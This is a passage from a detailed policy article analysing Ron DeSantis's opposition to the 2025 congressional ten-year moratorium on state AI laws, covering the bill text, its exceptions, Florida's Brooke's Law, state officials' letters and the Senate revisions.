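# Ron DeSantis's opposition to the 2025 federal ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

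## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed a proposal in the US Congress to bar states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. DeSantis spoke out against it in June, and on 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

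The provision carried the heading "Moratorium", and people on both sides used that name for it. It mattered because Congress had passed no general AI statute, so most American law written specifically for AI was state law. Tennessee, as IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported, had a law protecting artists' voices and images from unauthorized AI imitations. California had one due to take effect in 2026, which Government Technology named among those at risk, requiring developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Colorado had a broad AI statute, then a year old. Half the states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a Public Citizen tracker that Fortune (2025) cited. (A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying what they did not.)

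### How Congress can override the states

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire subject. Congress usually does so when it has set its own standard to replace the states' standards. The moratorium would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Hung (2026) contrasts a statute that displaces conflicting regulation with one that "threatens to erase the space for any local voice".

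Tax packages don't usually include AI policy, but this one could pass the Senate by simple majority. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. They were already using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, for the tax cuts. However, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budget effect out of a reconciliation bill. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, judges whether a provision qualifies.

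So the moratorium needed a connection to money. The section that contained it opened with $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, quoted in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025), thought supporters would argue that a patchwork of state laws slows the spread of commercial AI and so prevents the government from buying the systems it is funding. He expected critics to find this contrived, and it does seem so, since Tennessee's protection for singers has very little to do with whether the Commerce Department can replace its old software. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and championed the policy, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it was "not clear" the provision would survive a Byrd Rule challenge.

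### What the House text did

The version of *HR 1* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed would have barred states, counties, cities and other local bodies, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any of their own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

The bill would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, but it would not have repealed those laws or stopped legislatures from passing new ones. The ban applied to both existing and future laws. If it had taken effect with the rest of the act in July 2025, Colorado's statute could have stayed in the state code until the middle of 2035 with state officials unable to enforce it.

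The bill took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. It defined an AI system as any tool, hardware or data system that runs even partly on AI. Its definition of an automated decision system was broader. It covered any computation based on machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI that boils its result down to something simple, such as a score or a recommendation, and so replaces a human decision or materially influences it. A fairly simple statistical formula that ranks job applicants or prospective tenants would qualify, even if most people would not call it AI.

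The exceptions look generous until one sees how they fit together. One preserved any provision of state law to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty. The other preserved laws friendly to AI, and it had several conditions:

- The law's "primary purpose and effect" had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, easing its deployment, or streamlining procedures such as permits, zoning and procurement so as to speed its adoption.
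- The law could not impose substantive requirements on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or taxation, for instance) unless federal law imposed them too, or unless they came from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems without AI.

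The bill joined these conditions with "and", so a state law had to meet all of them to qualify for the exception. An ordinary state ban on deceptive business practices treats a chatbot the same as a door-to-door salesman, but its primary purpose is not to promote AI. Read literally, the exception therefore does not cover it. Such a law might still survive on the argument that it does not "regulate" AI systems in the first place.

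Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main defenders in the House, took roughly that view. He said that where a consumer protection law does not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that". In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the free-market R Street Institute called the moratorium's reach over general laws an open question. It thought courts might adopt the narrower reading, because they presume against preemption when a text is ambiguous. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought the committee's earlier draft could reasonably be read as sparing state privacy law, but she told The Markup (2025) that "we can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way".

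The ban's effect on laws written specifically for AI is easier to determine. It would have blocked enforcement of California's disclosure rule because the rule requires documentation only from AI developers. Prosecutors could still have brought criminal charges under deepfake laws, but the ban could have blocked provisions backed only by civil penalties.

### From the committee to the House floor

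Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text late on Sunday 11 May 2025, and the committee took it up two days later. At that meeting, Guthrie said Congress must do "our work" on AI in a "bipartisan way" and create a single national standard, Privacy Daily (2025) reported. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called the measure a "shocking surprise addition". Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike it. The amendment failed by 24 votes to 29, and the committee advanced the subtitle containing the moratorium by 29 to 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025).

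Republicans changed the wording before the floor vote. The committee's draft had covered any state law "regulating" AI. They then added the phrase about interstate commerce and the exception for criminal penalties, which a committee spokesperson told the IAPP was important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the moratorium struck out in the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor. The full House therefore never voted on the moratorium by itself, only on a package that also covered taxes, spending, Medicaid and much else.

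The House passed that package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025), every Democrat who voted opposed it, as did two Republicans, and a third Republican voted "present".

Twelve days later, one of the 215 members who had voted for the bill said she regretted her vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and then a close ally of Trump, wrote on X that she had not known about the section "on pages 278-279", according to the Washington Examiner. She called it a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no if she had known. With the same members voting, her switch alone would have sunk the bill. She added that she would vote against the whole package if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. The House vote therefore did not reflect the considered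 judgment of all 215 members on AI policy.

### The case for the moratorium

The idea dated from May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" for AI, modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. Cruz took up the comparison at a Senate hearing in May 2025, crediting the 1998 law with helping to keep states from stifling online commerce in its early years. He then asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year learning period or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he was not sure what a learning period meant but that one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great to him. The executives of Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave agreed. The 1998 act was much narrower than the moratorium, which would have stopped nearly every kind of state rule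 on AI.

Most supporters began with the cost of complying with different state laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, counted a thousand AI bills introduced in a little over four months, or almost eight a day. A company that sells one model nationwide would have to check it against each state's definitions, notices and audits, and where two states disagreed it would have to build two versions or obey the stricter law. Fred Humphries of Microsoft warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" in remarks quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Startups often cannot afford the lawyers that Microsoft can, and for this reason Obernolte insisted that the moratorium would help small firms more than Big Tech. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the same point in December 2025, when the moratorium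 had failed and he was promoting an executive order in its place. He said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025) that fifty states "running in fifty different directions" would be hard on small companies.

However, state legislatures had adopted just over 75 of the thousand bills partway through 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (2025). In the same article, Kak called the worry about startups a "smokescreen" and described the existing rules as targeted measures against the worst actors. Supporters of the ban can reply that the pace was rising, since states had enacted 84 such laws in all of 2024, and that a patchwork of state laws is easier to prevent than to undo.

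Supporters of the moratorium said competition with China made it urgent. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, said in The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. Even if he was right, the European Union has its own AI law, so it is an example of replacing local rules with common ones. Kelly's argument also depends on the premise that state laws like those then in force would slow American developers enough to matter in the race, which he asserted without evidence.

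The supporters' best argument, to my eye as to many lawyers', might seem to be the one about borders.

A developer may build a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third for customers everywhere. Sacks argued in a December 2025 post, reprinted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), that this "is clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Obernolte had made the interstate argument in committee in May. Cruz appealed to fairness between states. In a one-page summary that accompanied MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), he wrote that no one state should be able to "set AI rules for the entire country". A large state can come close to doing that, because companies often find it cheaper to follow California's rules everywhere than to treat Californians differently. These arguments make a good case that Congress may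 write the rules for AI, but they don't show that it should suspend the states' rules before it has written any.

In reply, Obernolte told the committee that "no one wants this to go on for ten years" and that Congress had to "get its act together" and pass a national framework. He thought the states were part of the reason it had not. State legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks", he said, and their resistance had already helped to stop a federal privacy law. He argued that Congress could act if the states were held back. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who said he liked local control, told NOTUS that for AI it "simply is not workable".

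Opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Pallone blamed House Republicans for the failure of the privacy bill, saying they had dropped it in 2024 at the technology industry's request. Opponents argued that Congress had failed to legislate even under pressure from the states, and that a ten-year ban would remove that pressure and give companies good reason to prefer delay. The House text set Congress no deadline, and the ban would have run its full term whether or not Congress passed a federal framework. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI law, supported a moratorium, but his spokesman said he would prefer one of two to four years.

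## What DeSantis said against the ban and why

DeSantis spoke against the moratorium at a bill signing in Jacksonville on 10 June 2025, nineteen days after the House passed it. Three of the four bills he signed dealt with sexual offenders. The fourth, HB 1161, known as Brooke's Law, requires online platforms to remove altered sexual images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Brooke Curry, the daughter of a former Jacksonville mayor, had campaigned for it. When she was in high school, someone took a picture from her social media and used AI to make it sexual, Orlando Weekly reported.

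After discussing Curry's case, DeSantis criticized a move in Congress to "kneecap the states" on AI by "banning states from being able to regulate it at all", Florida Politics reported. He said he wanted to be able to work with the Legislature on protections "if that's warranted". He gave the example of fabricated video, saying AI would soon let people "put words in your mouth" and show you saying the opposite of what you believe. He argued that states therefore had to "retain their ability to handle the emerging AI issues".

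Brooke's Law covers only sexual images, so it would not apply to the kind of video he described. He was mostly defending Florida's option to pass further laws, which he hadn't yet specified. The official account of the signing, the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Legislation to Protect Children Against Sexual Crimes*, left out his remarks on the moratorium.

This appears to be his only public statement on the moratorium between its release in May and the Senate vote on 1 July. He made most of his arguments later, when he was trying to stop Congress from reviving the idea.

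### His view of AI in mid-2025

On 27 June, between the news conference and the Senate vote, DeSantis vetoed HB 827, a bill to study how AI and automation were affecting jobs in Florida. It had passed the state House by 112 votes to 1 and the state Senate by 35 to 0. The bill directed a bureau of the state commerce department to carry out the study, report to the governor and the Legislature, and repeat the study at set intervals. The veto date comes from the official bill history, the Florida Senate's *Statewide Study on Automation and Workforce Impact* (2025). Turner (2025), in *Taking Issue with 'Tech Overlords'*, gave it as 30 June, the day the House received the veto message.

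DeSantis vetoed the AI study bill on the grounds that AI changes too fast. He wrote in a statement carried in the Alachua Chronicle's *Governor Ron DeSantis vetoes 4 bills* that the report "would likely be obsolete by the time it was actually published." Leonard Spencer, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, replied in The Capitolist's *DeSantis Vetoes AI Study Bill* (2025) that without a clear understanding of the trends "we risk being reactive rather than prepared." Spencer had a point, since repeating a state study at intervals is a fairly sensible way to follow something that keeps changing.

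On 7 July, ten days after the veto, DeSantis returned to Jacksonville and called AI's effects "very dangerous". He said Florida could not ignore AI, but "we can't just turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords." He promised a "coherent approach" and gave few details. At the end of July he spoke about AI on two consecutive days, in Panama City Beach and Orlando. Gollon (2025), in *Ron DeSantis Suggests Regulations on Artificial Intelligence*, quoted him predicting that people would use it "to scam, to cheat, to steal, to harm people", and worrying that it was already replacing the entry-level work that new graduates do. Gollon noted that the study DeSantis had vetoed a month earlier was on this subject. The veto suggests that in June he had not yet thought much about what Florida should do with the power he was defending. It doesn't contradict his opposition to the moratorium, because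 a governor can want a power and still turn down one use of it.

DeSantis's stated concerns were fraud, children, jobs and the power of a few companies. Some of his language resembles that of people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control or kill large numbers of people, but he seems to have meant something more ordinary. When he said on 7 July that it was important to "prevent AI from taking over everything", he was discussing school debate programs, according to Florida Politics. He came nearest to a catastrophic warning on 4 December, when he said that AI could "set off an age of darkness and deceit" (WLRN, *'Age of darkness and deceit'*, 2025), but he went on to talk about chatbots that groom children and data centers that use a lot of water. So far as press accounts show, he did not mention extinction, AI-designed weapons or loss of control in any of these 2025 appearances.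 State governments have long dealt with most of his stated concerns, which makes his case for state authority easier to defend than one built on speculation about future systems.

### Ten years against a fast-moving technology

"This stuff is progressing so quickly", DeSantis said on 10 June. At the same event he also said that technology moves faster than the Legislature, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Gov. Ron DeSantis signs bills targeting sexual offenders and AI deepfakes* (2025). The moratorium would have restricted state AI laws for ten years, four times as long as ChatGPT had existed when the House voted.

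Three analysts at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In Your Observer's *Ron DeSantis is dead wrong about AI* (2025), a column in a Sarasota newspaper, Max Gulker, Adrian Moore and Marc Scribner argued that nobody knows where AI is going, so legislators who write rules for it now are guessing. A law based on a bad guess goes out of date and also steers the technology away from uses that people might have valued, often without anyone finding out what those uses were. DeSantis's veto gives their argument some support, because if a report on AI is out of date before the state can publish it, a statute drafted in the same year is unlikely to last much longer.

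The disagreement is about which mistake is easier to undo. Florida's Legislature meets every year and can amend a statute that has turned out badly. Lifting the moratorium early would have taken another act of Congress, and the moratorium's own supporters complained that Congress was slow to act on technology. As the R Street Institute pointed out, the House text left Congress and federal agencies free to make rules at any time, but this helps only if Congress uses that freedom. The three analysts allowed that comprehensive AI legislation "may prove desirable in the future". If no one can say when, their argument supports a short pause that legislators would have to renew, but it can't easily justify a fixed ten-year term.

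### Children and victims of deepfakes

DeSantis made this argument most directly in a post on X on 4 December, while Washington was considering another ten-year ban. He wrote that a moratorium "would prevent FL from enacting important protections for individuals, children and families" (quoted in *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer*, Washington Examiner). That day he appeared with Megan Garcia, an Orlando mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long exchanges with a Character.AI companion chatbot. Garcia said the chatbot had engaged her son in sexual role-play and that an adult who did the same "would be in jail".

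His critics mainly answered that the law already covers such harms. Gulker, Moore and Scribner wrote that existing laws on child safety, discrimination and housing "apply equally to AI". The R Street Institute listed several laws the moratorium was not meant to affect, including those on defective products and on unfair and deceptive business practices. Garcia's case gives this argument some support, since she had sued Character.AI under ordinary liability law, with no AI statute to rely on.

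Deepfakes are a harder case for the critics because Florida legislators had already found existing law inadequate. The Florida House of Representatives' *Removal of Altered Sexual Depictions Posted Without Consent* (2025), a staff analysis of Brooke's Law, explained that many older laws against "revenge porn" do not apply when the victim's face is combined with a computer-generated naked body, since the intimate part of the image is not hers. In 2022, Florida made it a felony to promote such an image willfully and maliciously, but that law gave victims no way to make a website take the image down. Brooke's Law added one. The analysis also cited an estimate that 464% more deepfake pornographic videos appeared in 2023 than in 2022. Three Florida House committees approved the bill with no votes against it.

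Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance had a different objection. In Blaze Media's *AI faces death by a thousand state regulations*, he argued that state laws on sexual deepfakes now duplicate the federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and it too gives platforms 48 hours to remove them on request. Londoño cited a Pennsylvania law as an example. He wrote that having two statutes on one problem creates extra legal uncertainty for every company and a "regulatory nightmare" for small startups.

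This is probably the best reply to DeSantis on deepfakes, and it applies to Brooke's Law even better than to Londoño's own example, Pennsylvania's law, which the House text would have spared because it is a criminal law. A platform that already removes images within 48 hours to comply with federal law has little more to do to comply with Florida's. The state law helps victims because Florida's attorney general or a local state attorney can bring the case if federal officials are busy or uninterested.

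### Would the moratorium have blocked Brooke's Law?

DeSantis used the signing of Brooke's Law to criticize the moratorium. The moratorium would have stopped Florida from enforcing that law only if the law "regulates" AI systems and none of the moratorium's exceptions covers it.

The Florida Legislature's *Brooke's Law* (2025) does not mention artificial intelligence. It applies to websites and apps that mainly host material posted by users, and to sites that regularly publish altered sexual images of people who did not consent. These platforms had until 31 December 2025 to set up a process for removal requests and post a clear notice explaining it. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find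 and remove known identical copies. An image counts as altered if someone changed it by any "digital, electronic, mechanical, or other" means, so the law treats a fake made by hand in a photo editor the same as one made with AI.

This suggests that the law regulates platforms and pictures, not AI systems. If a court agreed, the moratorium would not have applied and the exceptions would not have mattered. But the definition of an AI system that the U.S. House of Representatives adopted included any tool or data system that runs even partly on AI. Social networks use AI to choose which posts to show people, so a platform's lawyers could have argued that the network is an AI system and that a law dictating what it must remove is "otherwise regulating" it. The courts' presumption against preemption would have favored Florida, but the R Street Institute noted that lawyers dispute whether it applies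 when a statute expressly overrides state law, as the moratorium would have.

Suppose the platform's lawyers had won that point. Florida would then have needed an exception.

The exception for criminal penalties would have preserved the 2022 felony but not the duties that Brooke's Law places on platforms, because the state enforces those duties through its consumer protection statute, with court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Being in the same section of the Florida code as the felony would not have protected them, since the House text exempted a provision only "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty.

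The other exception required a law to meet all of its conditions. Brooke's Law meets some of them, since it charges no fee, it treats AI and non-AI fakes alike, and federal law now imposes a similar duty. However, the law's "primary purpose and effect" also had to be clearing the way for AI or speeding its adoption, which is not true of a law for removing fake pornography. Gulker, Moore and Scribner wrote that the moratorium "explicitly exempted" generally applicable laws, and the R Street Institute likewise treated the conditions as separate exceptions. If they were right, Brooke's Law would have qualified, but the House text joins the conditions with "and," which counts against their reading.

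| Part of Florida's law | How it works | If a court held that it regulates AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Felony of promoting an altered sexual image (2022) | Prosecutors bring charges | Florida could still enforce it |
| Victim's claim against the person who promoted the image (2022) | The victim sues for damages or a court order | Unclear: the victim brings the case, not the state, and the same conduct is a felony |
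| Platform's duty to run a request process and post a notice | The state sues under consumer law | Florida could not enforce it |
| Platform's duty to remove the image and known copies | The state sues under consumer law | Florida could not enforce it |
| Platform's protection from liability for good-faith removals | The platform raises it as a defense | Probably unaffected, since it restricts nobody |

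Brooke's Law would probably have survived the moratorium, though only because it isn't really an AI law, and no court ever had to decide. Encode AI, an advocacy group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, warned that without state action victims of deepfake pornography "everywhere would still be vulnerable". That overstated the danger, given the new federal law and the moratorium's exception for criminal penalties. The companion chatbot rules that DeSantis proposed in December would have been a stronger example, because they single out AI products and the moratorium would have blocked them unless they carried criminal penalties.

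### An "AI amnesty"

On 8 December DeSantis wrote on X that Congress had not proposed "any coherent regulatory scheme" and had only tried to stop the states from acting for a decade, "which would be an AI amnesty" (Raw Story, *National GOP reamed by Ron DeSantis over AI oversight*). He has called it an amnesty ever since. In June 2026, when the White House was again looking for a way to override state laws, he called preemption without "a sensible federal framework" an "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

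The word "amnesty" is a little unfair. An amnesty forgives offenses, but the moratorium would have left criminal law in force and, on its supporters' reading, every general rule on fraud, negligence and discrimination too. DeSantis exaggerated in the same way on 4 December, when he said a ban meant "putting every state in handcuffs and not letting them do anything". The R Street Institute had answered this objection six months earlier by arguing that Congress has often overridden state rules without writing new ones of its own. Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' fares and routes in 1978, and it struck down state barriers to offering telephone service in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

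Those precedents show that Congress can remove state rules without replacing them, but they are weaker models for AI. When Congress let airlines set their own fares, a federal agency already regulated their safety, and a federal commission still oversaw the telephone companies. AI developers had no equivalent regulator in 2025. DeSantis's underlying complaint is therefore stronger than his slogan, because the moratorium would have removed the rules written for AI and left the public with laws written for other things, some of which, such as revenge porn laws, do not fit AI.

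### California's laws and Florida's powers

Many Republicans supported preemption because they disliked what California was doing. DeSantis responded to that argument on 15 December at a roundtable in Jupiter, Florida. According to Orlando Weekly, he said he didn't want California passing "woke" laws either, "but that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights". He added that technology companies' "muscle memory is to be woke" and that they didn't need California to tell them to be.

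This is a strong argument about fairness, since Florida had done nothing to deserve losing its powers. But it doesn't address the other side's worry that California's rules affect people in other states. Gulker, Moore and Scribner argued that without federal action a large state gains "de facto power to regulate the new technology across the entire country". If they are right, California's rules already partly govern the chatbots Floridians use, and Florida's freedom to pass its own laws does not change that. DeSantis's remark about muscle memory partly answers this worry, since it implies that the companies would behave the same way without California. He offered no evidence for that, and the remark deals only with political slant, not with the cost of complying with California's rules on documentation or testing.

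A narrower federal law could have met both concerns by stopping California from dictating how companies build their models while still letting Florida decide whether a chatbot may hold sexual conversations with a 14-year-old. The three analysts defended a moratorium on state laws "governing the design and performance of AI models", where one state's rules are most likely to affect other states. The House text was much broader, covering almost any state law that restricted an AI system.

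### Self-government

DeSantis's most frequent objection concerned who would make decisions about AI. At the end of July he complained that House Republicans had voted to leave Florida "at the beck and call of Silicon Valley Tech overlords", according to NTD's *DeSantis Announces 'Individual Bill of Rights' to Protect Floridians From AI* (2025). On 5 September he told a meeting of conservative state legislators that he wanted to be governed by "We the People", not "a handful of oligarchs in Silicon Valley". On 4 December he said a ban would "take away the rights of states" to protect their residents, as reported in Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights* (2025). He gave his fullest explanation at a Tallahassee roundtable, recorded in an undated clip with a machine transcript, PolitiQuote's *If you do do a 10 year amnesty where the states aren't…*. He argued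 that if the states may not act and the federal government has not acted, major changes to society arrive "through effectively corporate decree, and you don't get a vote on that."

One reply to DeSantis is that Floridians vote for Congress too. Gulker, Moore and Scribner pointed out that the framers of the Constitution deliberately gave the federal government power over interstate commerce, to promote political unity as well as prosperity. Trump argued more bluntly, in a December post quoted in Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order*, that there must be "only One Rulebook" or America would lose its lead in AI.

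On 4 December DeSantis suggested that a ten-year ban might be unconstitutional, but four days later he accepted that Congress "could, theoretically, preempt states through legislation". This concession weakens his argument about Florida's rights, because a good federal law would take away the state's powers as much as a bad one would. It does not weaken his argument from the Tallahassee roundtable. Trump called for one rulebook, but the moratorium did not provide one. If Congress had passed a national AI law that Floridians disliked, they would at least have lost a vote on actual rules, and could have campaigned to change them. Under the moratorium, companies would have made many of those decisions for as long as Congress did nothing.

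## Other state officials and the Senate's 99–1 vote

When DeSantis spoke against the moratorium in Jacksonville on 10 June 2025, 40 attorneys general and 260 state legislators had already written to Congress opposing it. Seventeen Republican governors did the same on 27 June. DeSantis was not one of the 17, and Florida is not on the attorneys general's published list.

### Three letters to Congress

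The attorneys general wrote to Congress on 16 May, three days after the House committee took up the text. Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, led the letter with two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont. *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment Prohibiting* (2025), from the Tennessee Attorney General's Office, lists attorneys general from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories.

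Their main complaint was that Congress would remove the states' rules without replacing them, which DeSantis later called an "amnesty". Adams (2025), in *Budget Bill's Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States' Ire*, quoted their list of the laws at risk, which included laws on deepfakes that mislead voters, on algorithms that set rents, and on telling customers when they are dealing with an AI. Skrmetti added that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough" to protect consumers from Big Tech. His office also claimed that the ban would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". This was an exaggeration, because federal consumer and civil rights law would still have applied to AI companies.

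The state legislators sent their letter on 3 June (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the signatories. They came from all 50 states, so at least one was from Florida. The lead signatories were Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, and Liz Larson, a Democrat in South Dakota's Senate.

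The legislators argued that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress and that state experiments can become the basis of better federal laws. They also pointed to "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which helped organize the letter, quotes this passage. The legislators noted that some of the laws at risk regulate more than AI.

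Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another of the letter's organizers, said there was "room for a debate" about overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. He objected that the moratorium was too broad and came with no framework.

A group of Republican governors wrote last, addressing Senate and House leaders. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group. *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress to Remove AI Regulatory*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, lists the other 16 signatories, who included the governors of Georgia, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. Ten of the 27 Republican governors, including DeSantis, did not sign.

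Florida's absence from the attorneys general's list does not mean much, because twelve other states were also missing and the governors of nine of those signed Sanders's letter. But only four states are missing from both the list and the letter: Florida, Texas, West Virginia and Kentucky, whose governor is a Democrat.

### How the governors' case differed from his

The 17 Republican governors (2025) supported the bill but wanted Congress to strip out the moratorium, which they described as "one small portion" of it, before Trump signed the rest. They called the bill "a win for the American people", praised its tax cuts and border measures, and endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". DeSantis did less to reassure the White House. In June he criticized Congress, and by July he was warning of "tech overlords".

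The governors mostly agreed with DeSantis on the substance. They too argued that AI would change a great deal in ten years and that Congress had no rules of its own ready. But their examples were better than his only one, Brooke's Law, which the moratorium would probably have spared. They cited Arkansas's laws on AI and copyright, on the use of a person's likeness without consent, and on sexually explicit AI images of real people, as well as a Utah law that requires disclosure when someone is interacting with AI.

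They also responded to the argument about China. They accepted that China was competing with the United States for dominance in AI, but said states had curbed AI's "worst excesses" while encouraging its growth, though they offered no evidence about growth.

The governors wrote that the provision would take away states' right to regulate AI "in any way". DeSantis had similarly spoken on 10 June of a ban on regulating it "at all". Both descriptions fit the House text, but by then the Senate was working on a weaker version.

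### Broadband money and the Byrd Rule

On 5 June, Ted Cruz replaced the flat ban with a condition on federal money, because several senators doubted that the House text would survive the Byrd Rule. Under his version, a state that enforced its AI laws would lose access to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet service. The parliamentarian approved this version on 22 June, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*.

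The argument over how much money a state could lose continued. On 27 June, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*, the parliamentarian ruled that the provision complied as long as its conditions applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI projects. Cruz declared the issue "settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI*, which described the new fund as optional.

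| Version | Length | States it would have bound |
|---|---|---|
| House text, 22 May | Ten years | All of them |
| Cruz's rewrite, 5 June | Ten years | States that wanted money from the $42 billion broadband program |
| Revised rewrite, late June | Ten years | States that took a share of a new $500 million AI fund |
| Blackburn–Cruz amendment, 29 June | Five years | States that took a share of the same $500 million fund |

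Each change that helped the provision past the Byrd Rule also made it less effective at limiting state AI laws. Supporters most wanted to restrain California, but critics replied, Adams reported, that California could refuse the money, since its share of the broadband program was $1.9 billion and its annual state budget was about $327 billion. The new fund offered even less, roughly $10 million per state on average. If the fund really was optional, DeSantis could have kept all of Florida's powers by turning down a fairly small grant.

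Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe the moratorium was optional. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she argued that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had to approve each state's broadband plan and could refuse unless the state accepted the new money with its conditions. The final wording, printed in the Congressional Record, partly supports her. It would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded to" a state that accepted any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws, and it did not limit this to the new money. A state that took $10 million might therefore have risked its whole broadband grant, though that clause would not have applied to a state that took nothing.

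### Which state laws would have survived

Cruz's side insisted that the moratorium did not threaten the laws people cared about most. The committee's majority said the text preserved states' authority over likeness and consumer protection, and did not affect "tech-neutral" laws on privacy, children's online safety and child sexual abuse material. Macarena Martinez, Cruz's spokeswoman, told Adams that the provision did not prohibit a "generally applicable law" in these areas.

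Skrmetti disagreed. On 26 June he wrote on X that the provision's broad definitions still created "too much risk" for Tennessee laws such as the ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices and images, and for the state's ability to deal with unforeseen harms.

The two sides were largely talking about different laws. Martinez was probably right that an old, tech-neutral statute against using a singer's face in an advertisement without permission would have survived. The ELVIS Act fits her description less well because Tennessee wrote it with AI imitations in mind, and sparing general laws would have done little to protect laws that states had passed to fill gaps in them.

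### The five-year deal

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium largely to protect musicians in her state and children online. On Sunday 29 June she announced a compromise with Cruz. Insurance Journal reported that it would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and let states regulate matters such as artists' voices and children's online safety, as long as their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

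The amendment replaced the House text's "and" with "or", so a general law would no longer also have had to promote AI to survive. That would have made Brooke's Law safer, but the amendment dropped the House's separate exception for criminal penalties.

The main problem was the burden test. The amendment listed child safety, child sexual abuse material and rights to one's name, image, voice or likeness as examples of general laws, but required such laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". In *The AI Moratorium*, two lawyers, Arnold and Bullock (2025), argued within hours that this would defeat Blackburn's purpose. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, they wrote, so its burden on AI is almost inherently disproportionate. They thought a court would apply the test to the whole list of examples, not just the last item, "a body of common law", because a comma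 separates the test from the list. They also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing a law that failed the test.

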